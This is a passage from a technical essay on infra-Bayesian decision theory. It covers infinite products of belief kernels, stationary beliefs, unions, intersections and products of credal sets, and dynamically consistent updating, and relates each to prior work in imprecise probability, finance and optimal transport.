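The range of payoffs matters here as well. Suppose payoffs lie in [0, 1] and K(x) is 1-Lipschitz. Comparing c with 0 gives K(x)(c) ≤ c, and comparing c with 1 gives K(x)(c) ≥ 1 − (1 − c) = c. Every 1-Lipschitz infrakernel therefore returns constants in [0, 1] and preserves the first stage on that domain, even if some of its masses are below 1. On all bounded functions, only C-additive beliefs return every constant. For example,

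K(c) = min(c, 0.9c + 0.1)

leaves constants in [0, 1] alone but lowers a sure payment of 2 to 1.9.

In finance, a normalised conditional risk measure assigns risk −u to a position u already known at the intermediate date. This follows in one line from conditional cash additivity. The projection result restates this for C-additive beliefs. When cash has an uncertain discount factor, financial theorists don't expect the result to hold, because a payment after the second stage is worth less than the same payment after the first.

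### Infinitely many stages

A learning agent has no fixed last stage, so it needs a belief over infinite sequences. Suppose that for each n, an infrakernel Kₙ assigns a belief about the next outcome to each finite history x₀, …, xₙ. Appel and Kosoy show that the joint belief over finitely many stages does not depend on how the stages are grouped. If all the Kₙ are C-additive, the finite joint beliefs are also consistent, meaning that dropping the last stage from one gives the one before it. The remaining step is to extend these beliefs to payoffs that depend on the whole sequence.

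When the outcome spaces are compact, let hₙ be the joint belief about the outcomes up to stage n. Because these beliefs are consistent, they define a single functional on the continuous functions that depend on finitely many outcomes. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, these functions uniformly approximate every continuous function on the space of infinite sequences. The functional is monotone and C-additive, hence 1-Lipschitz, so it has exactly one continuous extension to all continuous functions on that space.

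This approximation fails on non-compact spaces, so Appel and Kosoy use a different construction. They replace f with its infimum over chosen compact sets of outcomes after stage n, evaluate the resulting function with the first n stages, and let n go to infinity. They restrict the infimum to compact sets because the infimum over all later outcomes may not be continuous. For example, let x lie in [0, 1], let k be a natural number, and let f(x, k) = −min(1, kx). The infimum over k is 0 at x = 0 and −1 everywhere else, so it is discontinuous and h can't be applied to it.

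The limit doesn't depend on which compact sets we choose. To prove this, Appel and Kosoy build a compact set of sequences stage by stage. They allow an error of ε/2 at the first stage after x₀, ε/4 at the next and so on, which keeps the total error below ε. On this compact set f is uniformly continuous, so a long enough initial part of the sequence determines the value of f up to ε. The rest of the space contributes an error at most proportional to ε. Since each stage is 1-Lipschitz, later stages don't magnify earlier errors.

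Some control of this kind is necessary. Applying K(c) = min(2c, 1) n times gives min(2ⁿc, 1). As n grows, this tends to 1 for every c > 0, stays at 0 for c = 0, and falls without bound for c < 0, and no infradistribution has these values. Applying K(c) = min(c, 0.9c + 0.1) repeatedly gives min(c, 1) in the limit, which is an infradistribution. So C-additivity is not necessary for a limit to exist, at least in this one-outcome case. But the limit assigns 1 to a sure payment of 2, while a single stage assigns it 1.9, so the finite stages no longer match the infinite one.

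Appel later proved a version with weaker hypotheses. Besides the shared compactness condition, it requires only that the kernels be lower semicontinuous in x, be 1-Lipschitz in f and satisfy K(x)(c) ≥ c for every constant c. On all bounded functions, the new conditions on f are close to C-additivity. Any pair in the set of K(x) with total mass λ and constant b satisfies λc + b ≥ c for all large c, so λ ≥ 1, and the Lipschitz condition gives λ ≤ 1. All masses are therefore 1, and the conditions relax C-additivity only by allowing K(x)(0) to be positive. These positive amounts can add up over infinitely many stages, so the limit may be infinite. For payoffs in [0, 1], the weaker conditions also allow masses below 1.

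In ordinary probability theory, two theorems serve this purpose. Kolmogorov's extension theorem starts from a consistent family of finite joint distributions, and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem starts from a first distribution and a sequence of kernels. The infra-Bayesian theorem resembles the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in form, and for crisp kernels we can derive it from that theorem. Each measurable choice of one distribution from every credal set gives an ordinary distribution over infinite sequences. The compact sets described above contain at least 1 − ε of the probability under every such distribution. The worst case over these choices therefore agrees with the infinite semidirect product.

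In *Kolmogorov-type and general extension results for nonlinear expectations* (2018), Robert Denk, Michael Kupper and Max Nendel proved a robust version of Kolmogorov's extension theorem for consistent families of convex expectations that are continuous from above. This means that when payoff functions decrease to a limit, their expectations converge to the expectation of that limit. C-additive infradistributions have this property once the sign is reversed, because continuous functions that decrease to a continuous limit converge uniformly on every compact set by Dini's theorem, and compact almost-support limits the error outside a suitable compact set. Daniel Bartl's *Conditional Nonlinear Expectations* (2020) studies when conditional worst cases combine consistently and when a product of a set of distributions and a set of kernels is compact. Neither paper requires a reference distribution.

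The infinite product of C-additive kernels is therefore a variant of an earlier result. The extension to infinite sequences was already known, but Appel and Kosoy start from continuous kernels and prove that the result is again an infrakernel with compact almost-support. Appel's version for payoffs in [0, 1] with masses below 1 departs further from cash additivity, and the search found no earlier counterpart.

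### Beliefs that no longer change

When the same kernel applies at every step, the agent's belief about the current state may settle down. Suppose tomorrow is sunny with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 after a sunny day, and between 0.3 and 0.5 after a rainy one. If today's chance of sun lies between l and u, tomorrow's lies between

0.3 + 0.3l and 0.5 + 0.3u.

If the first day is certainly sunny, the intervals that follow are [0.6, 0.8], [0.48, 0.74], [0.444, 0.722] and so on. They approach [3/7, 5/7], or about [0.429, 0.714], which the rule leaves unchanged. Any other starting interval leads to the same limit, because each step multiplies each endpoint's distance from its limit by 0.3.

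Appel and Kosoy prove a general form of this result for a crisp kernel K from a Polish space X to itself. They assume that X has a complete metric d in which no two points are more than 1 apart, and that for some c < 1 the credal sets of K(x) and K(x′) are at most c·d(x, x′) apart for all x and x′. The distance between credal sets is the Hausdorff distance, under which two sets are close if every point of each is near a point of the other. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their expectations of a function with Lipschitz constant 1. Under these assumptions, exactly one crisp infradistribution is stationary, and the beliefs produced by applying K repeatedly to any crisp starting belief converge to it.

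The proof is an application of Banach's fixed-point theorem. Let f have Lipschitz constant 1. By the assumption on K, the function x ↦ K(x)(f) has Lipschitz constant c, so we can write it as c·g, where g has Lipschitz constant 1. If h and h′ are two crisp beliefs about today's state, their predictions for tomorrow differ at f by

|h(cg) − h′(cg)| = c·|h(g) − h′(g)|.

Each step therefore multiplies the largest such difference by at most c. The space of crisp beliefs is complete under this distance, so the iteration converges to a unique limit. The argument needs crispness because it takes c outside h, which requires h to be homogeneous.

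The contraction condition excludes some chains with more than one stationary belief. Suppose state 1 always leads to itself, while after state 2 anything is possible. Certainty of state 1 is stationary, and total ignorance is too, because an agent who can't exclude state 2 today can't exclude it tomorrow. The contraction condition fails because one of the distributions allowed after state 2 puts all its probability on state 2, and it is at distance 1 from the only distribution allowed after state 1. If contraction fails for one step but holds for some fixed number of steps, the theorem still applies to the kernel that combines those steps.

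When each of finitely many states has a single distribution and all distinct states are at distance 1, the smallest possible c is Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient from 1956. The imprecise version for finitely many states also predates infra-Bayesianism. In *Imprecise Markov Chains and Their Limit Behavior* (2009), Gert de Cooman, Filip Hermans and Erik Quaeghebeur showed that, under mild conditions, the credal set for the current state converges to a unique invariant credal set, whatever the initial one. They calculate with lower and upper expectations, as in the weather example.

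The stationary infradistribution theorem is a variant of these results. It assumes contraction in a metric instead of conditions on a finite chain, which extends the conclusion to infinite state spaces such as the natural numbers. Banach's fixed-point theorem for spaces of this kind is a special case, because a contracting map from X to itself is a kernel that sends each x to a single point with certainty.

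## Combining beliefs: unions, intersections and products

A semidirect product requires a belief about the second outcome for every value of the first. An agent often has less information, such as two reports about the same urn, or separate beliefs about two outcomes without knowing how the outcomes are related. For these cases, Appel and Kosoy define operations based on unions and intersections of sets of a-measures.

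### Two reports about one outcome

Suppose one report puts the probability of red between 0.3 and 0.45, and another puts it between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent who thinks that one of the reports is right, but has no probabilities for which, takes the union of the two sets. Its closed convex hull is the interval from 0.3 to 0.6, and every payoff function has the lower of its two values:

inf(h₁, h₂)(f) = min(h₁(f), h₂(f)).

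The bet on red is therefore worth 0.3. With an even prior over the reports, the agent would average 0.3 and 0.4 to get 0.35. An agent who trusts both reports takes the intersection, from 0.4 to 0.45, and values the bet at 0.4.

Aryal and colleagues call the union a "Knightian mixture", after the economist Frank Knight's term for uncertainty without probabilities. Their program stores a belief as a list of extreme minimal points, so it forms a union by merging two lists. To take the union of infinitely many beliefs, Appel and Kosoy require that the beliefs share a Lipschitz bound and compact almost-supports. Without shared almost-supports, the union could contain a point mass at every natural number, and no single compact set would hold most of the mass of each one.

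The value of an intersection is harder to compute. Appel and Kosoy call the intersection the supremum, because a smaller set gives a larger functional, and they prove that

sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = sup of p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂),

where p runs over [0, 1] and f₁ and f₂ over all payoff functions with p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₂ ≤ f.

An example with three outcomes shows why the formula needs mixtures. Let h₁ be the belief that outcome 1 has probability at least 0.4, and h₂ the belief that outcome 2 has probability at least 0.4. The bet f = (1, 1, 0) pays 1 if outcome 1 or outcome 2 occurs. Each belief alone gives f the value 0.4, because the remaining probability could fall on outcome 3. Together they give it the value 0.8. The formula gives the same value with p = ½, f₁ = (2, 0, 0) and f₂ = (0, 2, 0), because the mixture of f₁ and f₂ is f, and each has the value 0.8 under its own belief.

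### The same rule in convex analysis and in Walley

A pair (m, b) belongs to both sets exactly when b is at least h₁*(m) and at least h₂*(m). The conjugate of the supremum is therefore the larger of the two conjugates. In terms of functionals, an affine function lies above both h₁ and h₂ exactly when it lies above their maximum. The maximum may not be concave, but the same affine functions lie above its concave hull, the lowest concave function above it. Appel and Kosoy's formula computes this hull, since each point of the hull is a weighted average of points on the two graphs. The inequality in the formula does not change the result for bounded functions. If the mixture of f₁ and f₂ falls short of f, we can add the shortfall to both, and by monotonicity neither value decreases.

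R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's textbook *Convex Analysis* (1970) contains both halves of this correspondence. Up to closures, conjugation turns convex hulls of functions into maxima and maxima into convex hulls. The infimum and supremum formulas are the same results with the sign reversed.

For crisp beliefs we can move the weights inside the functionals, and the formula becomes

sup over g of h₁(g) + h₂(f − g).

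This is a case of Walley's natural extension, the highest price for f that follows from prices a person has already accepted. Someone who pays h₁(g) for g and h₂(f − g) for f − g has bought f for the sum of the two prices. In the example, a bet on outcome 1 and a bet on outcome 2, bought for 0.4 each, make up the whole bet for 0.8. For C-additive beliefs, which require keeping the weights, the formula agrees with Pelessoni and Vicig's convex natural extension of the two sets of prices.

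In 2005, Pauline Barrieu and Nicole El Karoui studied a closely related problem in finance, how two parties should split a position f to minimise their total capital requirement. The best split also maximises h₁(g) + h₂(f − g). For convex risk measures, however, the resulting penalty is the sum of the two penalties, while the supremum of two infradistributions has the maximum of the two as its penalty. The sum and the maximum are equal for credal sets, because every penalty is 0 or infinite.

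The example also shows why Appel and Kosoy changed the domain of their theory. If payoffs must lie in [0, 1], f₁ and f₂ can pay at most 1 on outcomes 1 and 2 and nothing on outcome 3. Neither can have a value above 0.4, so the supremum gives f a value of only 0.4, although the two beliefs together guarantee 0.8. Upper completion on [0, 1] causes this loss by adding to both beliefs an a-measure with mass 0.6 on outcome 3 and constant 0.4, which is therefore also in their intersection. Appel wrote that he spent a month trying to make such operations behave well on [0, 1] before giving up.

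### Beliefs that conflict

If one report gives the probability of red as exactly 0.3 and another as exactly 0.45, the sets have no common point and the formula has no finite value. With g = (t, 0), g is worth 0.45t under the second belief and −g is worth −0.3t under the first, so the zero payoff appears to be worth 0.15t for every t. In Walley's terms, the combined prices incur a sure loss, since a person who follows both reports would buy the bet at 0.45 and sell it at 0.3.

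A conflict can also leave a nonempty intersection that still isn't an infradistribution. Take the urn belief that attaches b = 0 to p = 0.45 and b = 0.05 to p = 0.3, and a second belief with these two constants swapped. Both sets contain every p between 0.3 and 0.45, with the constants

(0.45 − p)/3 and (p − 0.3)/3.

The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.375, where both equal 0.025. No point of the intersection has b = 0, so the supremum assigns 0.025 to a payoff of zero, which violates the normalisation h(0) = 0. Appel and Kosoy prove that the supremum is an infradistribution whenever it is normalised, meaning that it gives 0 the value 0 and 1 the value 1. Pelessoni and Vicig's extension also covers the unnormalised case, where the result is what their 2004 paper calls convex but not centered convex.

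Appel and Kosoy use compactness to show that an infinite family has a supremum if every finite subfamily has one. They compare this with domain theory, where pieces of information that are consistent in every finite combination have a joint limit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that closed convex credal sets form a complete lattice, in which any family has a largest lower bound (the intersection) and a smallest upper bound (the closed convex hull of the union). The empty set must be included so that conflicting beliefs also have a lower bound.

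### Pulling a belief back through a function

Sometimes an agent has a belief about a summary of the outcome and needs one about the outcome itself. Suppose its payoff is the number shown by a possibly loaded die, and it knows only that this number is odd with probability ½. Murphy can put all the odd probability on 1 and all the even probability on 2, so the lowest expected payoff is ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5.

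Let g be a continuous map from X to Y and h a belief over Y. The pullback of h is the least informative belief over X that agrees with h about g(x):

g*(h)(f) = sup of h(f′) over continuous f′ with f′(g(x)) ≤ f(x) for every x.

For the die, the best f′ is 1 on odd and 2 on even. On finite spaces, the best f′(y) is the minimum of f over the outcomes that g sends to y. On infinite spaces this minimum may be discontinuous, so the formula uses a supremum over continuous functions. The set of the pullback consists of all a-measures on X that g carries into the set of h.

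Appel and Kosoy impose two conditions. First, h must not depend on payoffs at points of Y that g never reaches, since no belief over X could produce such a dependence. Second, g must be proper, meaning that the preimage of any compact set is compact. If g sent the whole real line to one point, the pullback would contain every distribution on the line and would lack compact almost-support.

For an ordinary probability distribution on a finite Y, the pullback is the same as a construction that Arthur Dempster published in 1967. Dempster started with a distribution on one space and a map that assigns to each point of that space a set of possible points in a second space, and derived lower and upper probabilities on the second space. In the pullback, the map assigns to each y the set of all x with g(x) = y. For infradistributions with constants and total masses other than 1, the pullback is a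 variant of Dempster's construction.

### The free product and optimal transport

An agent with beliefs h₁ over X and h₂ over Y may have no information about how the two outcomes are related. Appel and Kosoy pull both beliefs back to X × Y along the projections and take their supremum, which they call the free product. For crisp beliefs, it contains every joint distribution whose marginals lie in the two credal sets. Unlike the staged product, it doesn't depend on the order of the factors.

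For the two coins, each with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, the bet on matching results is worth 0, because both coins could be fair and always land on opposite sides. If the chance of heads is exactly 0.6 for both, they can land on opposite sides in at most 80 per cent of cases, so the bet is worth 0.2.

If h₁ and h₂ are ordinary distributions μ and ν, the free product contains exactly the joint distributions with these marginals. Appel and Kosoy describe this set, which probabilists call the set of couplings of μ and ν. The further connection with optimal transport is original here and comes from none of the works named so far. Inserting the two pullbacks into the supremum formula and absorbing the weights p and 1 − p gives

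(μ ∗ ν)(f) = sup of μ(u) + ν(v), where u(x) + v(y) ≤ f(x, y) for all x and y.

This is the dual form of a problem that Leonid Kantorovich posed in 1942. Workers must move sand from piles distributed as μ into piles distributed as ν, and moving a unit from x to y costs f(x, y). A transport plan is a coupling of μ and ν, so the minimum total cost is the lowest expectation of f over all couplings. In the dual problem, a haulier charges u(x) to collect a unit at x and v(y) to deliver it at y, where u(x) + v(y) can never exceed f(x, y). By Kantorovich's duality theorem, the haulier's highest revenue equals the minimum cost.

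For the coins with a 0.6 chance of heads, we can take u = v = ½ on heads and −½ on tails. Then u + v is 1 for two heads, 0 for different results and −1 for two tails, so it never exceeds the bet's payoff. The expected values of u and v are 0.1 each, which confirms that the bet is worth at least 0.2.

The same identification links the free product to the stationary beliefs of the previous section. The distance between distributions used there equals (μ ∗ ν)(d), where the payoff function d is the metric on X. This follows from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, a case of the same duality.

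The free product of two ordinary distributions is thus a restatement of Kantorovich duality for bounded continuous costs. Its extension to credal sets also has a precedent, because Inés Couso, Serafín Moral and Walley included joint models that fix only the marginals in a survey of independence concepts around 2000, under the name "unknown interaction". For C-additive beliefs with penalties, a joint distribution Q has the constant

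max(α₁(Q_X), α₂(Q_Y)),

whereas in a staged product the penalties add. This makes the general free product a variant.

Without C-additivity, a free product may not exist, because both marginals of a joint measure must have the same total mass. One example combines a fair coin with the belief min(2c, 1) over a single outcome. The coin's measure has mass 1, and every point of the other belief with mass 1 has a constant of at least ½. Every common point then has a constant of at least ½ too, so a zero payoff would be worth ½ rather than 0. Appel and Kosoy show that such failures can't occur if both beliefs are homogeneous or if both are 1-Lipschitz. They again assume C-additivity to recover both original beliefs from the free product.

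### Independence in both directions

Under the free product, learning the first coin's result could completely reveal the second's. The staged product prevents this in one direction only. Appel later defined an independent product of crisp beliefs that prevents it in both. Its set contains every joint distribution whose conditional distributions of y given x all lie in the second credal set, and whose conditional distributions of x given y all lie in the first. It is the intersection of two staged beliefs, one for each order, each with total ignorance as its first stage.

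The independent product still allows the coins to be correlated. It contains, for example, the joint distribution in which two heads and two tails each have probability 0.2 and the two mixed results each have probability 0.3. Whatever one coin shows, the other matches it with probability 0.4, which is within the permitted range. The matching bet is therefore worth 0.4, as in the staged product, rather than the 0.48 it is worth for pairs of independent coins.

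A second bet from the previous section pays ½ if the first coin shows tails, and is otherwise a bet that the second coin shows heads. It has different values under the independent product and the staged product.

| Joint belief | What it assumes about dependence | Matching bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| free product | nothing | 0 | 0.20 |
| staged, first coin first | the first result tells nothing about the second | 0.4 | 0.44 |
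| staged, second coin first | the second result tells nothing about the first | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| independent product | neither result tells anything about the other | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| independent pairs | the coins are independent under every pair of biases | 0.48 | 0.44 |

"Tells nothing" means here that the agent's interval for the other coin stays the same.

Appel's main theorem about the independent product states that expectations factorise, as they do for independent random variables:

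(h₁ × h₂)(f·g) = h₁(f)·h₂(g),

where f depends only on x and g only on y. He states it for real-valued functions or functions into [0, 1], but in general it needs nonnegative ones. Let f be the constant −1 and let g pay 1 if the second coin shows heads. The left side is −0.6, because the worst case for −g is a high chance of heads, while the right side is −1·0.4 = −0.4.

Under any distribution in the set, the conditional expectation of g given x is at least h₂(g). For nonnegative f and g, the expectation of f·g is therefore at least h₂(g) times the expectation of f, and hence at least h₁(f)·h₂(g). A pair of independent variables, each with its own worst distribution, attains this value. The proof uses only the marginal of x and one of the two conditions on conditional distributions, so the staged product and the set of independent pairs also factorise. Factorisation characterises independence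 for ordinary distributions, but for credal sets it leaves several joint beliefs possible, and the value of the matching bet is 0.4 or 0.48 depending on which is used.

Appel also proves that the highest entropy in an independent product is the sum of the highest entropies in its factors. This property does not distinguish the products either, because the independent distribution has the highest entropy of all joint distributions with given marginals, and it belongs to every product in the table.

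The nearest concept in imprecise probability is the independent natural extension, which Gert de Cooman, Enrique Miranda and Marco Zaffalon developed for finite spaces in 2011. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) describes it as the unique joint model that results from combining local models with an assessment of epistemic independence, which is epistemic irrelevance in both directions. For two variables with finitely many values, it is the least informative joint belief whose conditional distributions all stay in the original credal sets, so Appel's definition restates it in this case. The factorisation theorem also carries over, because the proof above depends only on the set.

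Miranda and Zaffalon found in 2015 that the independent natural extension of lower previsions may not exist on infinite spaces. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* develops a version that always exists. Appel's version, a variant with continuity conditions, exists for any two crisp beliefs because both staged beliefs contain every product μ × ν, with μ from one credal set and ν from the other.

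Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, work out a medical example that lies between these products. Given a disease, one symptom has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and another between 0.7 and 0.9. The free product, which assumes nothing about dependence, puts the probability of both symptoms between 0.3 and 0.8, while the independent product puts it between 0.42 and 0.72. Edalat and colleagues describe an event by a region where it definitely occurs and a region where it definitely doesn't. If only the definite occurrences are independent, they multiply the lower ends but use a bound of Maurice Fréchet's for the upper end, which gives 0.42 to 0.80. If the definite non-occurrences are independent too, they also multiply the upper ends, which gives the same interval as the independent product.

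Programming language theorists have encountered the same dependence on order. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) restore commutativity by naming each source of uncertainty and tracking which names a computation uses. An imprecise coin flip becomes a variable whose weight is left free. For two coins with separate names, the probability of a match is a formula in two free weights, and its minimum is 0.48 in either order. This corresponds to the last row of the table, where Murphy must choose both biases before the first toss.

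The choice of product also affects computation. For n tosses with a separate interval at every history, the staged credal set has one extreme point for each way of choosing one endpoint at each of the 2ⁿ − 1 histories. Ten tosses give 2¹⁰²³ extreme points, far too many to list, while backward evaluation takes only 1,023 minima. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) likewise observes that calculating with lower previsions can be more efficient than with credal sets.

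### Averages and fixed points

An ordinary distribution on the interval [0, 1] has a mean, which is also a point of the interval. Appel asked which spaces X have an analogue of the mean for imprecise beliefs. This analogue must be a continuous rule that assigns a point of X to each belief over X, and it must assign x to the belief that is certain of x. For a belief about beliefs, averaging in one step or in two must give the same point. He calls a space with such a rule an infra-algebra. On [0, 1], the rule assigns each belief its worst-case expected value.

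Appel's theorem covers compact metrisable spaces and a-measures with λ + b ≤ 1. The rule exists exactly when X has a continuous way of averaging points under a distribution, a continuous way of taking the greatest lower bound of a compact set, a highest point, and a law that connects averages and lower bounds. For two sets C and D, the law is

p·inf C + (1 − p)·inf D = inf(p·C + (1 − p)·D),

where the set on the right contains every average of a point of C and a point of D. For C = {0.2, 0.8}, D = {0.4, 0.6} and p = ½, the averages are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and both sides equal 0.3.

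The constants make the highest point necessary. Appel again treats b as the probability of an extra outcome with the highest value, and 1 − λ − b as the probability of another with the lowest. Such beliefs are then credal sets on X with two added points, which brings the theorem close to earlier work on programs that combine random choice with choices by an adversary. Regina Tix, Klaus Keimel and Gordon Plotkin built domain models of this mixed choice from convex sets, and Jean Goubault-Larrecq built equivalent models from functionals that he called previsions, after Walley. Filippo Bonchi, Ana Sokolova and Valeria Vignudelli later showed that convex semilattices give the corresponding algebraic description of finitely generated convex sets of distributions. A convex semilattice has averages, a combination operation such as the minimum, and the same distributive law. An appendix to *Interval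 POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses this description to justify tracking a robot's beliefs with convex sets. Appel's theorem is a variant of the convex semilattice result, with compact spaces in place of finitely generated sets and an added highest point.

The ordering of beliefs gives another way to find stationary beliefs. Appel starts from total ignorance on a compact space and applies a crisp kernel K repeatedly. Each credal set contains the next, and their intersection is the least informative belief that K leaves unchanged. In the weather example, the intervals for the chance of sun are [0, 1], [0.3, 0.8], [0.39, 0.74] and so on, converging to [3/7, 5/7]. This method applies Kleene's fixed-point theorem from computer science. Unlike Banach's theorem, it doesn't require K to be a contraction, so it also covers kernels with several stationary beliefs, where it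 gives the largest one.

The result can jump when the kernel changes slightly. On the unit square, let Kₙ move every point 1/n of the way to the centre. For each n, the only stationary belief is certainty of the centre. As n grows, Kₙ approaches the identity map, for which the construction returns total ignorance. Appel proves only Scott continuity, which concerns increasing information.

Edalat and colleagues use the same order. They treat the compact sets of distributions on a compact metric space as a domain, with smaller sets higher up, and show that the lower and upper probabilities of events are Scott-continuous in the set. They also study a two-state Markov chain with interval probabilities. If the chance of sun is t after a sunny day and s after a rainy one, the stationary probability of sun is s/(1 − t + s). This increases in both s and t, so the lower ends of the weather intervals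 give the minimum, 0.3/0.7 = 3/7, and the upper ends give the maximum, 0.5/0.7 = 5/7, as before. They assume one unknown transition matrix that stays fixed, whereas Murphy may choose a new one every day, but both assumptions give the same range for this chain.

Their paper does not mention or cite infra-Bayesian work, but Aryal and colleagues, writing on infra-Bayesianism, cite the paper as related work on credal sets.

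## Updating on an observation: an older rule in a new form

The staged and combined beliefs of the last two sections are those an agent holds before it observes anything. Once it learns that some outcomes did not occur, it needs a new belief about the rest. For a single distribution, Bayes' rule gives that belief. For a set of distributions, economists and statisticians have proposed several rules, which can lead to different rankings of the same bets. Appel and Kosoy's rule depends on what the agent would have received if the observed event had not occurred.

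### Payoffs outside the event

Let Z be the observed event and f a payoff function on Z. The belief h can only evaluate functions defined on all outcomes, so the agent must also specify payoffs outside Z. The off-history utility g gives the value of what would have happened had Z not occurred. Write f⋆g for the function that equals f on Z and g outside it. The updated belief is

(h|g)(f) = [h(f⋆g) − h(0⋆g)] / [h(1⋆g) − h(0⋆g)].

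The subtraction gives the zero payoff the value 0, and the division gives the constant payoff 1 the value 1.

If h is a single distribution μ, then μ(f⋆g) is the sum of a part from Z and a part from outside it. The outside part is the same in every term, so it cancels. This leaves the expected payoff on Z divided by the probability of Z, which is Bayes' rule, and g has no effect. With a set of distributions, the worst-case distribution Murphy picks depends on f and g together, so the outside part does not cancel.

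The formula fails if h(1⋆g) = h(0⋆g). By monotonicity, every payoff function on Z with values in [0, 1] then has the same worst-case value, so nothing the agent does after the observation can improve that value. For a single distribution, the equality holds exactly when Z has probability 0.

On infinite spaces, f⋆g may be discontinuous at the edge of Z. Appel and Kosoy therefore also allow a continuous likelihood L(x), the probability of the observation given outcome x, and replace f⋆g by Lf + (1 − L)g. They derive this version from the rule for events by adding a second outcome that records whether the observation occurred.

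### An urn with three colours

In another of Ellsberg's experiments, a ball is red with probability 1/3, blue with an unknown probability p between 0 and 2/3, and green otherwise. Murphy puts the remaining 2/3 on whichever of blue and green pays less, so

h(f) = f(red)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(blue), f(green)).

The agent now learns that the ball is not green. If it would have received c on green, with c between 0 and 1, the updated value of a payoff function into [0, 1] is

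[f(red) + 2·min(f(blue), c)] / (1 + 2c).

The table compares this with updating every distribution separately by Bayes' rule and then taking the worst case.

| Update | Bet on red | Bet on blue |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g = ½ | ½ | ½ |
| g = 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| every distribution separately | 1/3 | 0 |

In the last row, the probability of red after the observation is (1/3)/(1/3 + p), which is lowest at p = 2/3. The probability of blue is lowest at p = 0. These two values don't depend on g.

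Suppose the agent receives 1 if the ball is green and must choose whether to bet on red or blue otherwise. Before the draw, the worst-case expected payoff, including the payoff on green, is 1/3 with a bet on red and 2/3 with a bet on blue, so the agent plans to bet on blue. If it updates every distribution separately when it learns that the ball is not green, it prefers red and would pay 0.1 to switch. Its payoffs are then 0.9 on red, −0.1 on blue and 1 on green. The worst-case expected payoff before the draw is then about 0.233, compared with 2/3 under the original plan.

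The infra-Bayesian update can't produce this reversal. It subtracts a constant from every h(f⋆g) and divides the result by a positive constant, so the agent ranks payoff functions f on Z exactly as it did before the update, when g gave the payoffs outside Z. This agreement between plans and later choices is called dynamic consistency.

### The rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler

Gilboa and Schmeidler published the same ranking rule in 1993. In Pires's description (*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, 2002), a person prefers one act to another after an event if they preferred it beforehand when both acts gave the same fixed results outside the event. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this the h-Bayesian update rule, where h stands for the fixed results. Their h corresponds to the off-history utility g, not to the infradistribution h.

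In an early exposition, Appel listed one of the theory's main innovations as the extra data that make a dynamically consistent update possible. Kosoy later wrote that the correct update rule was already in Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper. She wrote that they treat beliefs only as orders on actions, without a-measures or nonlinear functionals, "but the result is equivalent". She thinks the infra-Bayesian formulation has some advantages, but sees the main novelty in the combination with reinforcement learning.

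For ranking bets, the infra-Bayesian update therefore restates the older rule. But the numerical values contain more information than the ranking. On a single outcome, the earlier functionals h(t) = t and h(t) = min(1.5t, 0.5t + 0.5) rank all sure payments in the same order, yet averaging each with other beliefs gives different results. An agent that averages hypotheses after an observation needs the numerical values.

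The two theories also use the fixed results differently. Gilboa and Schmeidler focus on special choices, such as the best possible prize. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the payoffs that its own plan would have produced. So two agents with the same prior belief and the same observation can value a bet on blue differently if they would have received different amounts on green.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what economists call consequentialism, the principle that preferences after an event should depend only on outcomes inside the event. The infra-Bayesian ranking satisfies this principle once g is fixed, but changing g can change the ranking. Pires assumes that conditional preferences don't depend on what the agent would have received outside the event, and from this derives the rule of updating every distribution separately. Pires concedes that this rule is extreme, since it keeps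 distributions that gave the observed event very little probability, but argues that a cautious person should discard a distribution only if it can't be the true one.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) start instead from dynamic consistency, which implies Bayes' rule under expected utility, and ask what it implies for maxmin preferences. Their rules apply Bayes' rule to a subset of the distributions, and this subset can depend on the choice problem. Their form of dynamic consistency requires the plan chosen beforehand to stay optimal among the plans that agree with it outside the event, which is weaker than preserving the whole ranking.

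### The best prize outside the event

Gilboa and Schmeidler call the rule pessimistic if the fixed result outside the event is the best prize. Pires explains the name by saying that the agent is disappointed that the event occurred, because it would otherwise have received the best prize. If payoffs lie in [0, 1], the best prize is 1, so the infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 is the pessimistic rule.

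It is also closely related to a rule from the theory of belief functions, which Dempster began and Glenn Shafer developed in 1976. Let v(A) be the worst-case value of a bet that pays 1 if A occurs, and let N be the event that Z does not occur. For an event A inside Z, the update with g = 1 gives

[v(A or N) − v(N)] / [1 − v(N)].

This is the Dempster–Shafer conditioning rule.

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event its highest probability and updates them by Bayes' rule. In the three-colour urn, this leaves only p = 2/3, so red has probability 1/3 and blue 2/3, the same values as with g = 1. Pires reports that the Dempster–Shafer and maximum-likelihood rules coincide for preferences that can be represented both by multiple priors and by a non-additive probability.

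The rules can differ for other credal sets. Let ℓ again be the shortfall 1 − f on Z, and count it as 0 outside Z. For a credal set, the update with g = 1 gives

1 − max μ(ℓ) / max μ(Z),

where a different distribution may attain each maximum. Maximum likelihood computes the shortfall only for distributions that attain the maximum of μ(Z).

For example, take the segment between the distributions (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and suppose the agent learns that outcome 3 did not occur. Maximum likelihood keeps only the first distribution, which gave this event the highest probability, 0.6, so bets on outcomes 1 and 2 are worth 2/3 and 1/3. Updating with g = 1 instead gives them values of 1/6 and 1/3. Before the observation, an agent that would receive 1 on outcome 3 values the two bets at 0.5 and 0.6, so maximum likelihood reverses its ranking.

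The disagreement disappears if we enlarge the set to include every distribution that respects the same lower probabilities of events. This adds (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which also assigns probability 0.6 to the event. Maximum likelihood then values a bet on outcome 1 at 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, as the update with g = 1 does. So g = 1 is always the pessimistic rule, but it matches maximum-likelihood updating only for some sets, such as the enlarged one.

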